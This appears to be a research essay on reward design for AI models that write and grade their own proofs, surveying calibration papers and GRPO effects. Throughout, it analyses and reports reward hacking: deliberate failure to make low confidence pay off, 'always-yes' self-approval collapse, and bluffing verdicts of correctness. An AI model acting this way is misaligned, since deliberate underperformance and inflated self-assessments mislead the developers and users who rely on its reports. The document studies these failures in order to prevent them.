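As a simple case, suppose the verifier only accepts (1) or rejects (0), and let *p* be the probability that the generator assigns to acceptance. A verdict of 1 earns an average reward of *p*, and a verdict of 0 earns 1 − *p*. The best verdict is therefore 1 whether the generator is 51% or 99% confident of acceptance.

A finer scale wouldn't help. If the generator could report any number *q* from 0 to 1, its average reward would be pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is linear in *q* and highest at *q* = 1 whenever *p* is above one half. So a generator that is 60% confident gets a higher average reward by reporting 100% than by reporting 60%. The formula is not a strictly proper scoring rule, and it doesn't reward calibrated confidence.

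A reader who sees a verdict of 1 can conclude at most that the generator gave the proof a better than even chance of being accepted. The reader can't use the verdict to rank two proofs that both received a 1. The DeepSeek search that uses the most compute gets a finer scale by averaging the scores from its 64 critiques of each proof.

The Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does reward calibrated confidence. It pays 1 − (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a generator with a 60% belief in success, the two rules compare as follows:

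| Reported confidence | Average under 1 − \|q − outcome\| | Average under 1 − (q − outcome)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For any belief *p*, the average Brier reward equals

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. Exaggerating from 0.6 to 1 lowers the expected reward by 0.4² = 0.16, which is the difference between 0.76 and 0.60 in the table.

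Squaring the difference instead of taking its absolute value would not be enough to fix DeepSeek's reward, because the generator can give only three verdicts. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that under rules like Brier's, a model that can report only certain confidence values does best by choosing one of the two on either side of its true belief. With two outcomes and three verdicts, the Brier rule would make 0.5 the best report for every belief between 25% and 75%.

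Partial credit also makes a single predicted score ambiguous. If the penalty is the squared error in the predicted score, the generator does best to report the mean score it expects. A prediction of 0.5 could mean that the generator is sure the proof has a small omission, or that it considers the proof equally likely to be perfect or worthless. To distinguish these cases, the generator would have to give a probability for each of the three possible scores. Tan and colleagues cover only answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, and leave partial credit to future work.

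### What training with the Brier rule has found

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds the Brier rule to ordinary reinforcement learning. A model gives an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence *q*. Its reward is the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one) minus (*q* − outcome)². The paper proves that the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability *p* that it is right. With an honest report, the average reward is *p*², so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more on average.

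The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on two kinds of task. One was a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack information. The other task was 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and found the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers. The average of these gaps is the calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

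| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: with Brier rule | Calibration error: ordinary training | Calibration error: with Brier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

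Calibration improved greatly on the training tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration error fell by about half but remained above 0.20, which is still large, so calibration learned on one kind of problem transfers only partly to another.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty, the error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier rule had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

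A model can learn to give a reliable probability without learning to tell the reader where the argument is weak. In mathematics, the researchers found that the written analyses stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps of the solution. To improve them, they first trained a variant on 500 solutions with analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This reduced the calibration error on mathematics to 0.08, but accuracy on the five other datasets fell to 43.8%.

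Later studies have found different effects of the Brier reward on accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that it was one of two methods that made Qwen3-8B less accurate overall. On the 2024 AIME, a US competition with numerical answers, accuracy was 32.8% with the Brier reward and 40.0% after ordinary training, while calibration error was 0.224 with the Brier reward and 0.515 after ordinary training. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gap is about two problems. On the easier MATH-500 problems, accuracy was slightly higher with the Brier reward, at 90.2% compared with 88.0%.

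*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in AIME accuracy for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 20.8% to 16.3%, but almost none for a model with 30 billion, from 26.9% to 26.3%. Across all eight benchmarks, the larger model's accuracy was 64.2% with the Brier rule and 64.0% without it. The loss may therefore mainly affect smaller models on hard problems.

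Even a proper rule doesn't guarantee that a model will use the whole scale. Ma and colleagues found that the Brier-trained model's confidence collapsed towards extreme values. He and colleagues found that their Brier-trained model reported only multiples of 0.1, although its prompt allowed any number of decimals. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a 2026 paper, Qwen3-14B trained on trivia questions with a similar reward, and its average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 steps while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the rule may still work, but the result shows that calibration can be hard to obtain.

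The training algorithm can also cause miscalibration, even with a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used a logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling one gene would strongly affect a trait of a cell. With standard GRPO, the model was highly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.29. The error fell to 0.04 when they stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

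Their explanation is that most predictions in a group eventually lean the same way. When the outcome confirms them, their rewards are close together, so dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the advantage of the boldest predictions. When the outcome contradicts them, the rewards are spread out, so dividing by the large standard deviation shrinks the penalty for boldness. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, includes a proof that this division can also flatten predictions or shift them towards particular outcomes. Damani and colleagues had left the division out of their training.

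This result doesn't transfer directly to DeepSeek, because each proof in a DeepSeek group has its own score, while all the predictions in a gene-experiment group are scored against the same outcome. The result does show that calculations of the best verdict assume training that maximises average reward, which standard GRPO does only approximately.

A squared penalty can also work when the model doesn't write down a confidence. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a score from the probability that the model assigns to one special token immediately after its solution, and uses a squared error to train this score to match the verifier's 0 or 1. The method needs at most one extra token, but it produces no critique. It also weights correct and incorrect solutions differently to keep the more common kind from dominating training, so the score isn't necessarily the probability that the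 solution is correct.

There is some evidence on how well models predict whether their proofs will be accepted, though not on the effect of training them to do so. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), models wrote proofs for 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science and stated their confidence before an external verifier read them. The verifier accepted 15.6% of the proofs from GPT-5.6 Sol at its second-highest reasoning setting, and the model's calibration error was 4.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 had a smaller error, 2.0 points, but the verifier accepted only 2.3% of its proofs. A model with that acceptance rate could get such a small error by giving every proof a confidence near 2%, even if it couldn't tell which ones would pass.

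### The confidence above which claiming success pays

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is like a single bet on the proof, and the rewards determine how confident the generator should be before it bets on success. Suppose that an accurate verdict adds *a* to the reward for an accepted proof and *b* to the reward for a rejected one. Claiming success then earns more whenever pa is greater than (1 − p)b, or

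p > b / (a + b)

Under DeepSeek's weights, *a* and *b* are both 0.24, so the threshold is one half. At 60% confidence, claiming success earns an expected total reward of 0.60, and admitting failure earns 0.552. Doubling the weight of the self-analysis would double the difference but leave the threshold at one half.

The reward in FABSVer, Pan and colleagues' method, has a lower threshold. FABSVer checks final answers against an answer key, but the calculation would be the same for proofs that a verifier accepts or rejects.

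| | Model labels it correct | Model labels it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average if 40% likely to be right | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Here *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.25/0.75, or one third. The reward therefore favours claiming success on answers with between a 33% and 50% chance of being right, even though they are more likely wrong than right.

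Pan and colleagues chose these values to make right answers worth much more than wrong ones, because they consider solving harder than checking. They also wanted to give the highest reward only when both the answer and the verdict are right. Neither aim requires a threshold of one third. Raising the reward for a right answer labelled incorrect from 0.5 to 0.75 would still meet both aims and would move the threshold to one half.

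A developer who considers false claims worse than needless doubts could raise the threshold further. Suppose accepted proofs earned 1.00 with a verdict of 1 and 0.98 with a verdict of 0, while rejected proofs earned 0.18 with a verdict of 0 and nothing with a verdict of 1. The threshold would be 0.18/0.20, or 90%, and every accepted proof would still earn far more than any rejected one. But the generator would gain only 0.02 from recognising that a proof is sound.

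The Brier rule combines bets at every threshold between 0 and 1. A bet with threshold *t* gives a reward of 1 − *t* for success, −*t* for failure, and 0 if the model declines it. A model that states a confidence of 0.7 accepts every bet with a threshold below 0.7 and declines the rest. He et al. prove that adding up these bets and doubling the total gives exactly the reward that Damani et al. used. That reward therefore distinguishes a confidence of 51% from one of 99%, while a single bet with threshold one half doesn't.

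A proper rule can also weight the mixture of bets towards caution. Tan and colleagues designed proper rules that put more or less weight on high thresholds than the Brier rule does. They trained three small models with these rules, and the models generally became less overconfident as the penalty for overconfidence increased. The exception was one model on one mathematics dataset, where many responses were badly formatted.

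Models can also learn particular thresholds. In one study, He and colleagues stated the threshold in the prompt and used a version of the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which grows as the threshold rises. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the requested 90%.

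An earlier attempt at this had failed, with models behaving the same at every threshold. He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages depend on how many responses got each reward, not on how far apart the rewards are. When the researchers put the division back into their own method, the model stopped responding to the threshold.

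This matters for FABSVer's threshold of one third, which exists only because an accurate verdict adds twice as much reward for a right answer as for a wrong one. Responses with accurate and inaccurate verdicts earn 1.0 and 0.5 in a group where every answer is right, and 0.25 and 0 in a group where every answer is wrong. If half the verdicts in each group are accurate, standard GRPO gives the accurate ones an advantage of 1 and the others −1 in both groups, so the difference disappears. It remains only in groups with both right and wrong answers. The threshold a model learns could therefore be closer to one half than the reward table implies.

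### How the meta-verifier can move the threshold

DeepSeek's threshold of one half holds only if critiques of both kinds pass the meta-verifier's check equally well. They may not, because the meta-verifier penalises invented flaws but not missed ones.

Let m<sub>0</sub> be the average ms of critiques that name flaws and give a verdict of 0, and m<sub>1</sub> the average ms of clean critiques that give a verdict of 1. With *p* again the probability of acceptance, the two choices earn:

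- Claim success: 0.76p + 0.24p × m<sub>1</sub>
- Admit failure: 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p) × m<sub>0</sub>

Claiming success earns more when

p > m<sub>0</sub> / (m<sub>0</sub> + m<sub>1</sub>)

| m<sub>0</sub> | m<sub>1</sub> | Threshold for claiming success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 20% |

If critiques that name flaws score half marks on average, DeepSeek's reward has the same threshold as FABSVer's. The check that Shao's group added to make critiques truthful would then encourage the proof writer to claim success more often on doubtful proofs.

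The calculation assumes that the verifier gives only 0 or 1, that the generator chooses between those two verdicts, and that m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the same for every proof. The last assumption is the weakest. A generator that has found a definite gap can name it and expect full marks, so its threshold stays near one half. If it detects only that something may be wrong, it may have to guess at a flaw. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance of rejection but has only a 40% chance of naming a real flaw in a rejected proof, and gets an m<sub>s</sub> of 0 if it names a false one. With m<sub>0</sub> at 0.4, the threshold is about 29%. The 30% chance of acceptance is just above that, so claiming success earns slightly more reward than admitting failure. The reward favours admitting failure least when the generator has strong evidence of an error but can't locate it.

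The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Shao and colleagues report an average quality of 0.96 for the verifier's critiques, but they don't separate critiques that name flaws from those that find none. If half the critiques named flaws and all the others scored 1, m<sub>0</sub> would be 0.92 and the threshold 48%, a negligible change. But the generator's critiques of its own proofs could be worse, especially on problems harder than those in the verifier's validation set.

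DeepSeek could estimate the threshold from its training records. It would estimate m<sub>0</sub> from critiques that give a 0 to proofs the verifier also rejected, because a wrong verdict of 0 on an accepted proof gets no agreement reward whatever its ms. It would estimate m<sub>1</sub> from clean critiques of accepted proofs. To test whether the generator follows this threshold, researchers could have the verifier score each proof many times, use the acceptance rate as a rough substitute for *p*, and find the rate at which the generator starts to claim success more often than not. A switch near one third, rather than one half, would suggest that the risk of a low critique score is discouraging the generator from admitting doubt, although overconfidence could produce the same pattern. Changing the penalty for invented flaws and retraining would help separate these explanations.

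## Can a model earn more by failing on purpose or by approving everything?

The calculations so far showed which verdict earns the most for a given proof. But the generator also writes the proof, and it receives one reward for the whole response. It can therefore raise its agreement reward by writing proofs that are easier to judge, such as obviously wrong ones. If the generator answers an olympiad problem with "this follows directly from the definitions" and gives itself a 0, the verifier will almost certainly give it a 0 too.

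A model may answer wrongly, or decline to answer, so that its low confidence turns out to be right. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) describes the same risk as becoming "calibrated but wrong". By contrast, a model whose own verdicts determine its reward has an incentive to approve everything it writes.

### Why a genuine attempt usually pays more

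Suppose that the verifier gives only 0 or 1, that every critique passes the meta-verifier's check (ms = 1), and that the generator has a probability *p* below one half of writing an accepted proof. Its best verdict on a genuine attempt is then 0. If the verifier accepts the proof after all, the generator earns α for the proof and nothing for the wrong verdict. If the verifier rejects it, the generator earns β for the accurate verdict. The two strategies earn on average:

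- Genuine attempt: αp + β(1 − p)
- Deliberate failure, admitted with a 0: β

The attempt earns (α − β)*p* more than failing on purpose, so trying is better whenever α is greater than β. With DeepSeek's weights of 0.76 and 0.24, the attempt earns 0.24 + 0.52*p*, while failing on purpose earns 0.24. When *p* is above one half, the best verdict is 1 and the attempt earns *p*, which is also well above 0.24.

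Attempting a very hard problem earns only slightly more than failing on purpose. At a 10% chance of success, an attempt earns 0.292, and at 1% it earns 0.245. Partial credit widens the margin, because a proof that the verifier scores at 0.5 earns 0.38 for its quality alone. The length limit narrows the margin, because a long attempt that runs out of room before the self-analysis earns nothing, while a one-line failure always fits. At a 10% chance of success, attempting loses its advantage if more than about 18% of attempts run out of room.

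Damani and colleagues prove a general version of this safeguard for proper scoring rules. Their reward is a bonus for a correct answer minus a penalty that depends on the stated confidence. At low confidence, a correct answer gets a larger penalty than a wrong one, and the bonus must be at least as large as this difference at every confidence level. Under the Brier rule, the difference at confidence *p* is

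(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p

This is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. So for any fixed bonus, a model with a low enough chance of success does better by failing on purpose.

### What happens when calibration outweighs correctness

To test the safeguard, Tan and colleagues disabled it by doubling the Brier penalty and leaving the bonus at 1. A model that reports its true chance of success, *p*, then earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, compared with *p*² under the normal weight. At a 30% chance, an attempt earns −0.12 instead of 0.09, while failing on purpose with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0 under either weight. With the doubled penalty, failing on purpose therefore earns more than trying on every question where the chance of success is below one half.

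They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on several datasets, including math problems from DeepMath and BigMath and modified HotpotQA questions that again lack some of their source paragraphs.

| Test questions | Accuracy: correctness reward only | Accuracy: normal Brier penalty | Accuracy: doubled Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
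| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |

By the end of training, the model sometimes gave up and answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA it lost the largest share of its accuracy on hard questions, as the calculation predicts. The other two datasets fit the prediction less well. On DeepMath the model stopped answering correctly even on easy problems, many of which it probably had a better than even chance of solving. On BigMath the model did not collapse, although it solved only a third of the hard problems. The incentive makes the collapse possible, but whether it happens seems to depend on the data. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when it happens to future work.

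Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the logarithmic rule. In a toy task, Qwen2.5-7B was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the Brier rule, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic rule, it learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but no correct answers. When they trained the same model on the modified HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic rule lowered accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5%, and they saw no sign of deliberate failure. They measured this accuracy on questions with both key paragraphs present, so they could have missed a model that gave up only when a paragraph was missing. Tan and colleagues' smaller model did give up under the same rule, and its accuracy on the easy questions fell to 20.2%.

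The most extreme version rewards calibration alone. Damani and colleagues continued training a model they had trained for accuracy, using only the Brier penalty. Its accuracy fell to zero as it switched to empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. They then repeated the run but applied the reward only to the tokens of the uncertainty analysis and the confidence, leaving out the reasoning and the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08. This is good evidence that the danger comes from rewarding the answer's tokens for being predictable, which DeepSeek's single reward also does to the proof's tokens. However, calibration was worse than in the model trained for accuracy and calibration together, which had an error of only 0.03.

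*Scaling with Confidence* keeps the single reward and compares the model's answers with those it gave before training. The model loses reward for a wrong answer to a question it previously always got right, and gains reward for a right answer to one it previously always got wrong. Deliberately failing questions it could already answer therefore lowers its reward. To apply this to proofs, a developer would have to run the verifier on many proofs of each problem before training starts.

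### How the critique score could make failure profitable

DeepSeek's weights satisfy the condition α > β, but the calculation assumed that critiques of all failed proofs score equally well. An obviously broken proof has one glaring flaw, which the generator can describe correctly. A serious attempt at a hard problem usually fails more subtly, and the generator may list one real flaw and one imaginary one. Under Shao and colleagues' rubric, that critique gets an ms of 0.5.

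If critiques of obvious errors earn an ms of 1 and critiques of subtle ones earn 0.5, the two strategies earn:

- Genuine attempt: 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.12 + 0.64p
- Deliberate failure: 0.24

Deliberate failure then earns more reward when *p* is below 0.12/0.64, or about 19%. The generator can't avoid this by claiming success, because that earns only *p*.

| Average ms for critiques of genuine failures | Deliberate failure pays more when *p* is below |
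|---|---|
| 1 | never |
| 0.96 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 19% |

These figures are calculations, and Shao and colleagues don't report that their generator fails on purpose. The real gap may be small. The verifier's critiques had an average ms of 0.96, and Shao and colleagues write that the finished generator typically identifies the genuine issues in its proofs of problems it hasn't fully solved. But flaws are probably hardest to describe in proofs of the problems the generator is least likely to solve, so an average over all problems could hide a larger gap on those problems, where it matters.

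Standard GRPO could widen the range. Suppose the chance of success is 25%, so that a genuine attempt earns 0.28 on average and a deliberate failure earns less, 0.24. A group of four responses contains one deliberate failure and three genuine attempts, all with a self-verdict of 0. GRPO then gives the deliberate failure these advantages:

| Accepted proofs among the three attempts | Probability | Advantage of the deliberate failure |
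|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 1.73 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.26 |
| 2 | 14% | −0.78 |
| 3 | 2% | −1.73 |

The average advantage is about 0.48, so training would reinforce deliberate failure even though it earns less reward than trying. The cause is again the division by the standard deviation, which magnifies a lead of only 0.12 when all the attempts fail and shrinks the penalty for not trying when one succeeds. Without the division, the average advantage would be −0.03 and training would favour trying.

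A generator can admit failure without having failed on purpose. If it makes real progress, reaches a step it can't prove, and writes in the proof that the step is missing, it also gets a 0 from the verifier and 0.24 in total. A reader would much prefer this proof to a one-line dismissal, but both get the same reward.

### Safe scores and empty solutions in joint training

DeepSeek's generator learns to write and judge in one response. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model on the two tasks side by side, and two ways such training can collapse. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote programs for about 24,000 coding problems, and test cases determined whether each program was correct. It then read its programs in pairs and scored each from 1 to 10. The researchers rescaled this score to a number *v* between 0 and 1 and compared it with the true result *y*, which was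 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one.

Singh and colleagues describe a "safe bet collapse", in which the model gives every program a middling score to avoid being badly wrong. Its scores then can't distinguish good programs from bad ones. To prevent this, they give a score v a reward of 1 − |v − y| only if it is within 0.2 of the truth y, and no reward otherwise. To earn anything, the model must therefore give a correct program at least 0.8 and an incorrect one at most 0.2.

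Average reward alone doesn't explain this collapse. Without the threshold, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5, but choosing whichever of 0 and 1 is more likely to be right earns at least as much on average. A score of 0.5 can at best tie, though it may still be attractive early in training, when the model can't yet tell good programs from bad. In a variant that scored one program at a time, Singh and colleagues found that removing the threshold made the model worse at writing programs. They give no figures for this and don't explain how middling scores would cause it.

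A similar threshold in DeepSeek's reward would reward only an exact match, because its scores are half a point apart. The best verdict would then be the most likely score instead of the median. In the earlier example, where scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 had probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45, the best verdict would change from 0.5 to 1. The threshold would remove the reward for hedging, but the generator would give a score of 1 to a proof that will probably not get full marks.

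The "empty solution loop" is closer to deliberate failure. If the model also earns reward for judging pairs in which both programs are wrong, it may drift towards writing empty or trivially wrong programs, because it can easily earn that reward by scoring them near 0. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the model to judge only pairs that contain at least one correct program. They say the loop may happen but report no run in which it did. In their set-up, the reward for judging appears to apply only to the judgment's tokens, so it could push the model towards empty programs only through the weights that the two tasks share, whereas DeepSeek's reward applies directly to the proof's tokens.

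With both remedies in place, training on the two tasks together did no visible harm. The model's first attempts were correct more often than those of a model trained only to write programs, by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Singh and colleagues didn't test the pairing rule separately, so its contribution is unknown.

DeepSeek could adopt a version of the pairing rule by giving the agreement reward only in groups where the verifier accepts at least one proof. In the GRPO example above, a group without an accepted proof would then provide no training signal, and the average advantage of deliberate failure would change from 0.48 to about −0.25. The rule would protect effort on hard problems, but it would also remove much of the generator's training to report failure on those problems, because the agreement reward trains this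 most strongly in groups with no accepted proof.

### When the model's own verdict sets the reward

A company without a good outside verifier could let a model grade its own work and use the grade as the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Cohere's Command R7B. The task was to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. For each instruction, another model had written a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B wrote a response, answered the questions about it, and received a reward based on the share of "yes" answers. Simple programs could check the actual requirements, but the researchers used them only to measure the results.

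The model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse," in which the model approves nearly every response to every question, so its reward rises while its responses get worse.

They give two reasons. First, the writer and the judge are the same model, so the judge is likely to be overconfident about the kind of response the writer produces most easily. Second, an update can raise the average reward either by making good responses more likely or by making the judge score the responses the model already writes higher. Both change the same weights, and nothing in the training algorithm favors the first.

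To keep the judge strict, Dash and colleagues also trained it on a fixed set of "gold" responses with known correct answers. They penalized "yes" votes on responses that had failed some part of the checklist, and had the judge vote several times on each question. In some runs they also trained the judge on the model's recent responses, using only questions on which the votes were fairly clear.

| Training | IFEval score | Steps |
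|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 0 |
| Self-judging without safeguards | 55.1% | 400 |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 74.8% | 100 |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, weaker penalty | 75.6% | 100 |
| The same with recent responses added | 76.3% | 100 |
| The same with 8 votes | 77.0% | 100 |

The weaker penalty worked better, possibly because the stronger one also suppressed correct "yes" votes. All the protected runs used both gold examples and a penalty, so it is unclear which of these prevented the collapse. These runs also stopped after 100 steps, a quarter as long as the unprotected run, so a slower drift might not have appeared yet.

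The most useful comparison for DeepSeek's design is a run in which the judge was a fixed, untrained copy of Command R7B. After 200 steps the score was 73.8%, almost exactly where it had started. The judge was too weak to teach the model anything, but the model didn't collapse. This suggests that the other run collapsed mainly because training could change the judge, not because the judge was weak, though the comparison isn't exact because the run with the fixed judge was shorter.

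If DeepSeek replaced the verifier's score with the self-verdict s′, the score and self-verdict would always agree, and with ms = 1 the reward would be 0.76s′ + 0.24. The model could then earn 1.00 for any proof, however bad, by giving it a verdict of 1. The meta-verifier wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't penalise missed flaws.

### What remains with an outside verifier

With an outside verifier, the generator's verdict of 1 doesn't change the proof's score, and whenever the verifier gives a 0, the generator earns 0.24 less than it would with the right verdict. Approving everything therefore lowers the average reward by 0.24 times the share of rejected proofs, which is 0.168 per response if the verifier rejects 70% of proofs and 0.024 if it rejects 10%. This penalty shrinks as the generator improves, unless the developer keeps adding problems it often fails to solve.

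An outside verifier doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Dash and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrongly approved about 28% of the requirements that Command R7B's responses had failed according to rule-based checks. Training with it as a fixed judge still raised the IFEval score to 84.2%. The judge made errors from the start, but it couldn't become more lenient during training.

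The generator can still learn to write the kinds of flawed proof that the verifier accepts, which earn the full reward. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, this kind of error seems to have done little harm. With the true requirements as the checklist, training with GPT-OSS-20B reached 85.9% after 200 steps, compared with 87.2% for the rule-based checks. But a missing keyword is much easier to detect than a gap in a proof, so the harm could be far greater in mathematics.

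DeepSeek's verifier is also only partly external, because its later versions start from a model that also writes proofs and learn from labels that models produced. A tendency to approve too much could therefore pass from one round to the next, though more slowly than in Soft-SVeRL. The developer could detect this by testing each new verifier on a fixed set of proofs, scored by human experts and kept out of training, and checking whether the share of flawed proofs it accepts rises.

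## When does reinforcement learning end in honest verdicts, and when in bluffing?

The thresholds calculated so far treat the model's abilities as fixed, but training changes those abilities. A model can get better at finding flaws if it keeps trying, but it gets no more practice once it stops reporting them. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that this difference can decide whether training ends in honest verdicts or in bluffing. The models in that paper judge logic puzzles and short programs instead of their own proofs, so an exact checker can test every flaw they report.

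### A reward that pays for an unchecked claim

In one task, a model reads a short Python function and labels it correct or buggy. If the verdict is "buggy", the model must also give a counterexample, which is a call on which the function fails but a reference solution works. The reward depends on the verdict and any counterexample.

| Response | Reward if the program is correct | Reward if the program is buggy |
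|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | b | b |
| "Buggy", with a valid counterexample | Cannot happen | r |
| "Buggy", without one | 0 | 0 |

Answering "correct" earns a reward because otherwise the model would do best to call every program buggy. But no single function call can confirm that a program is correct, so without labels for the true answers, true and false claims of correctness must earn the same reward. When a program is buggy, the model can bluff by calling it correct, which always earns b, or look for a counterexample, which earns r with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding valid ones.

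A single GRPO group shows which response training favours. Suppose the model answers *n* times on one buggy program, with *k* bluffs and *n* − *k* attempts at a counterexample. A bluff earns b and an attempt earns pr on average, so the group's average reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting it from each payoff gives the expected advantages:

A<sub>bluff</sub> = ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

A<sub>attempt</sub> = (k/n) × (pr − b)

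For example, let b = 0.6, r = 1 and p = 0.5, with two bluffs and six attempts. The average reward is 0.525, so each bluff has an advantage of 0.075 and each attempt −0.025. Changing the mix changes the size of these numbers but not their signs. Training therefore favours attempts in every mixed group if pr is greater than b, and bluffs if it is smaller. This gives the baseline prediction that honesty survives when

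pr/b > 1

A group that contains only bluffs teaches the model nothing, so once attempts have disappeared, training has no way to bring them back.

This calculation resembles the earlier one for when claiming success gives a higher expected reward. In that one, *p* was the generator's own belief, which nobody can observe directly, but here it is a success rate that a developer can measure before training starts.

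### Testing the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on three tasks. The first uses Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and if-then rules, and asks whether a goal follows from them. The answer "derivable" earns 1 with a valid proof and b = 0.6 without one, because a checker can't distinguish a failed proof of a true claim from a bluff. The answer "underivable" earns r if it comes with a valid refutation, which lists what does follow from the facts, and 0 otherwise. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 11,700 solved puzzles. One set of puzzles needed proofs two levels deep and another needed three.

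For the Python task, they made one small change to each reference solution, such as swapping a comparison operator, and kept the 7,358 changed programs that failed a test. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on this task, with b = 0.3.

In the third task, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. It received 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three payoffs leaves the advantages unchanged and puts the task in the same form, with b = λ for abstaining and r = 1 + λ for a right answer. Abstaining has the safe payoff here, so a collapsed model says "I don't know" to problems it could have solved.

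They measured *p* for each model and then trained the model at payoffs on both sides of the predicted threshold, for 100 or 160 steps in most runs. Runs they classed as collapsed ended with at most 20% honest verdicts, and surviving runs ended with at least 66%. An honest verdict here means the right verdict on a buggy program or an underivable goal, or an attempted answer in the mathematics task.

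| Task and model | *p* before training | pr/b where every run collapsed | pr/b where every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, pre-trained on valid evidence | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, pre-trained on valid evidence | 0.77 | None collapsed | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
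| Python, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The table gives the closest such ratios on each side of the turning point. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, even though Bottman and Oblomkov fitted no constants to get this threshold. The evidence is strongest for depth-2 Datalog, with four runs at 0.95. Most of the other figures come from one run each, and the gap for Python is wide because the runs with ratios between 1 and 2 were still recovering when training stopped.

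A further test is to pre-train the model on valid evidence, using an earlier round of reinforcement learning in which b = 0 and only valid proofs and refutations earn reward. This raises *p* without changing the later payoffs. With r/b fixed at 1.39, the original depth-3 model had a ratio of 0.92 and survived in none of three runs, while the pre-trained model had a ratio of 1.07 and survived in all three.

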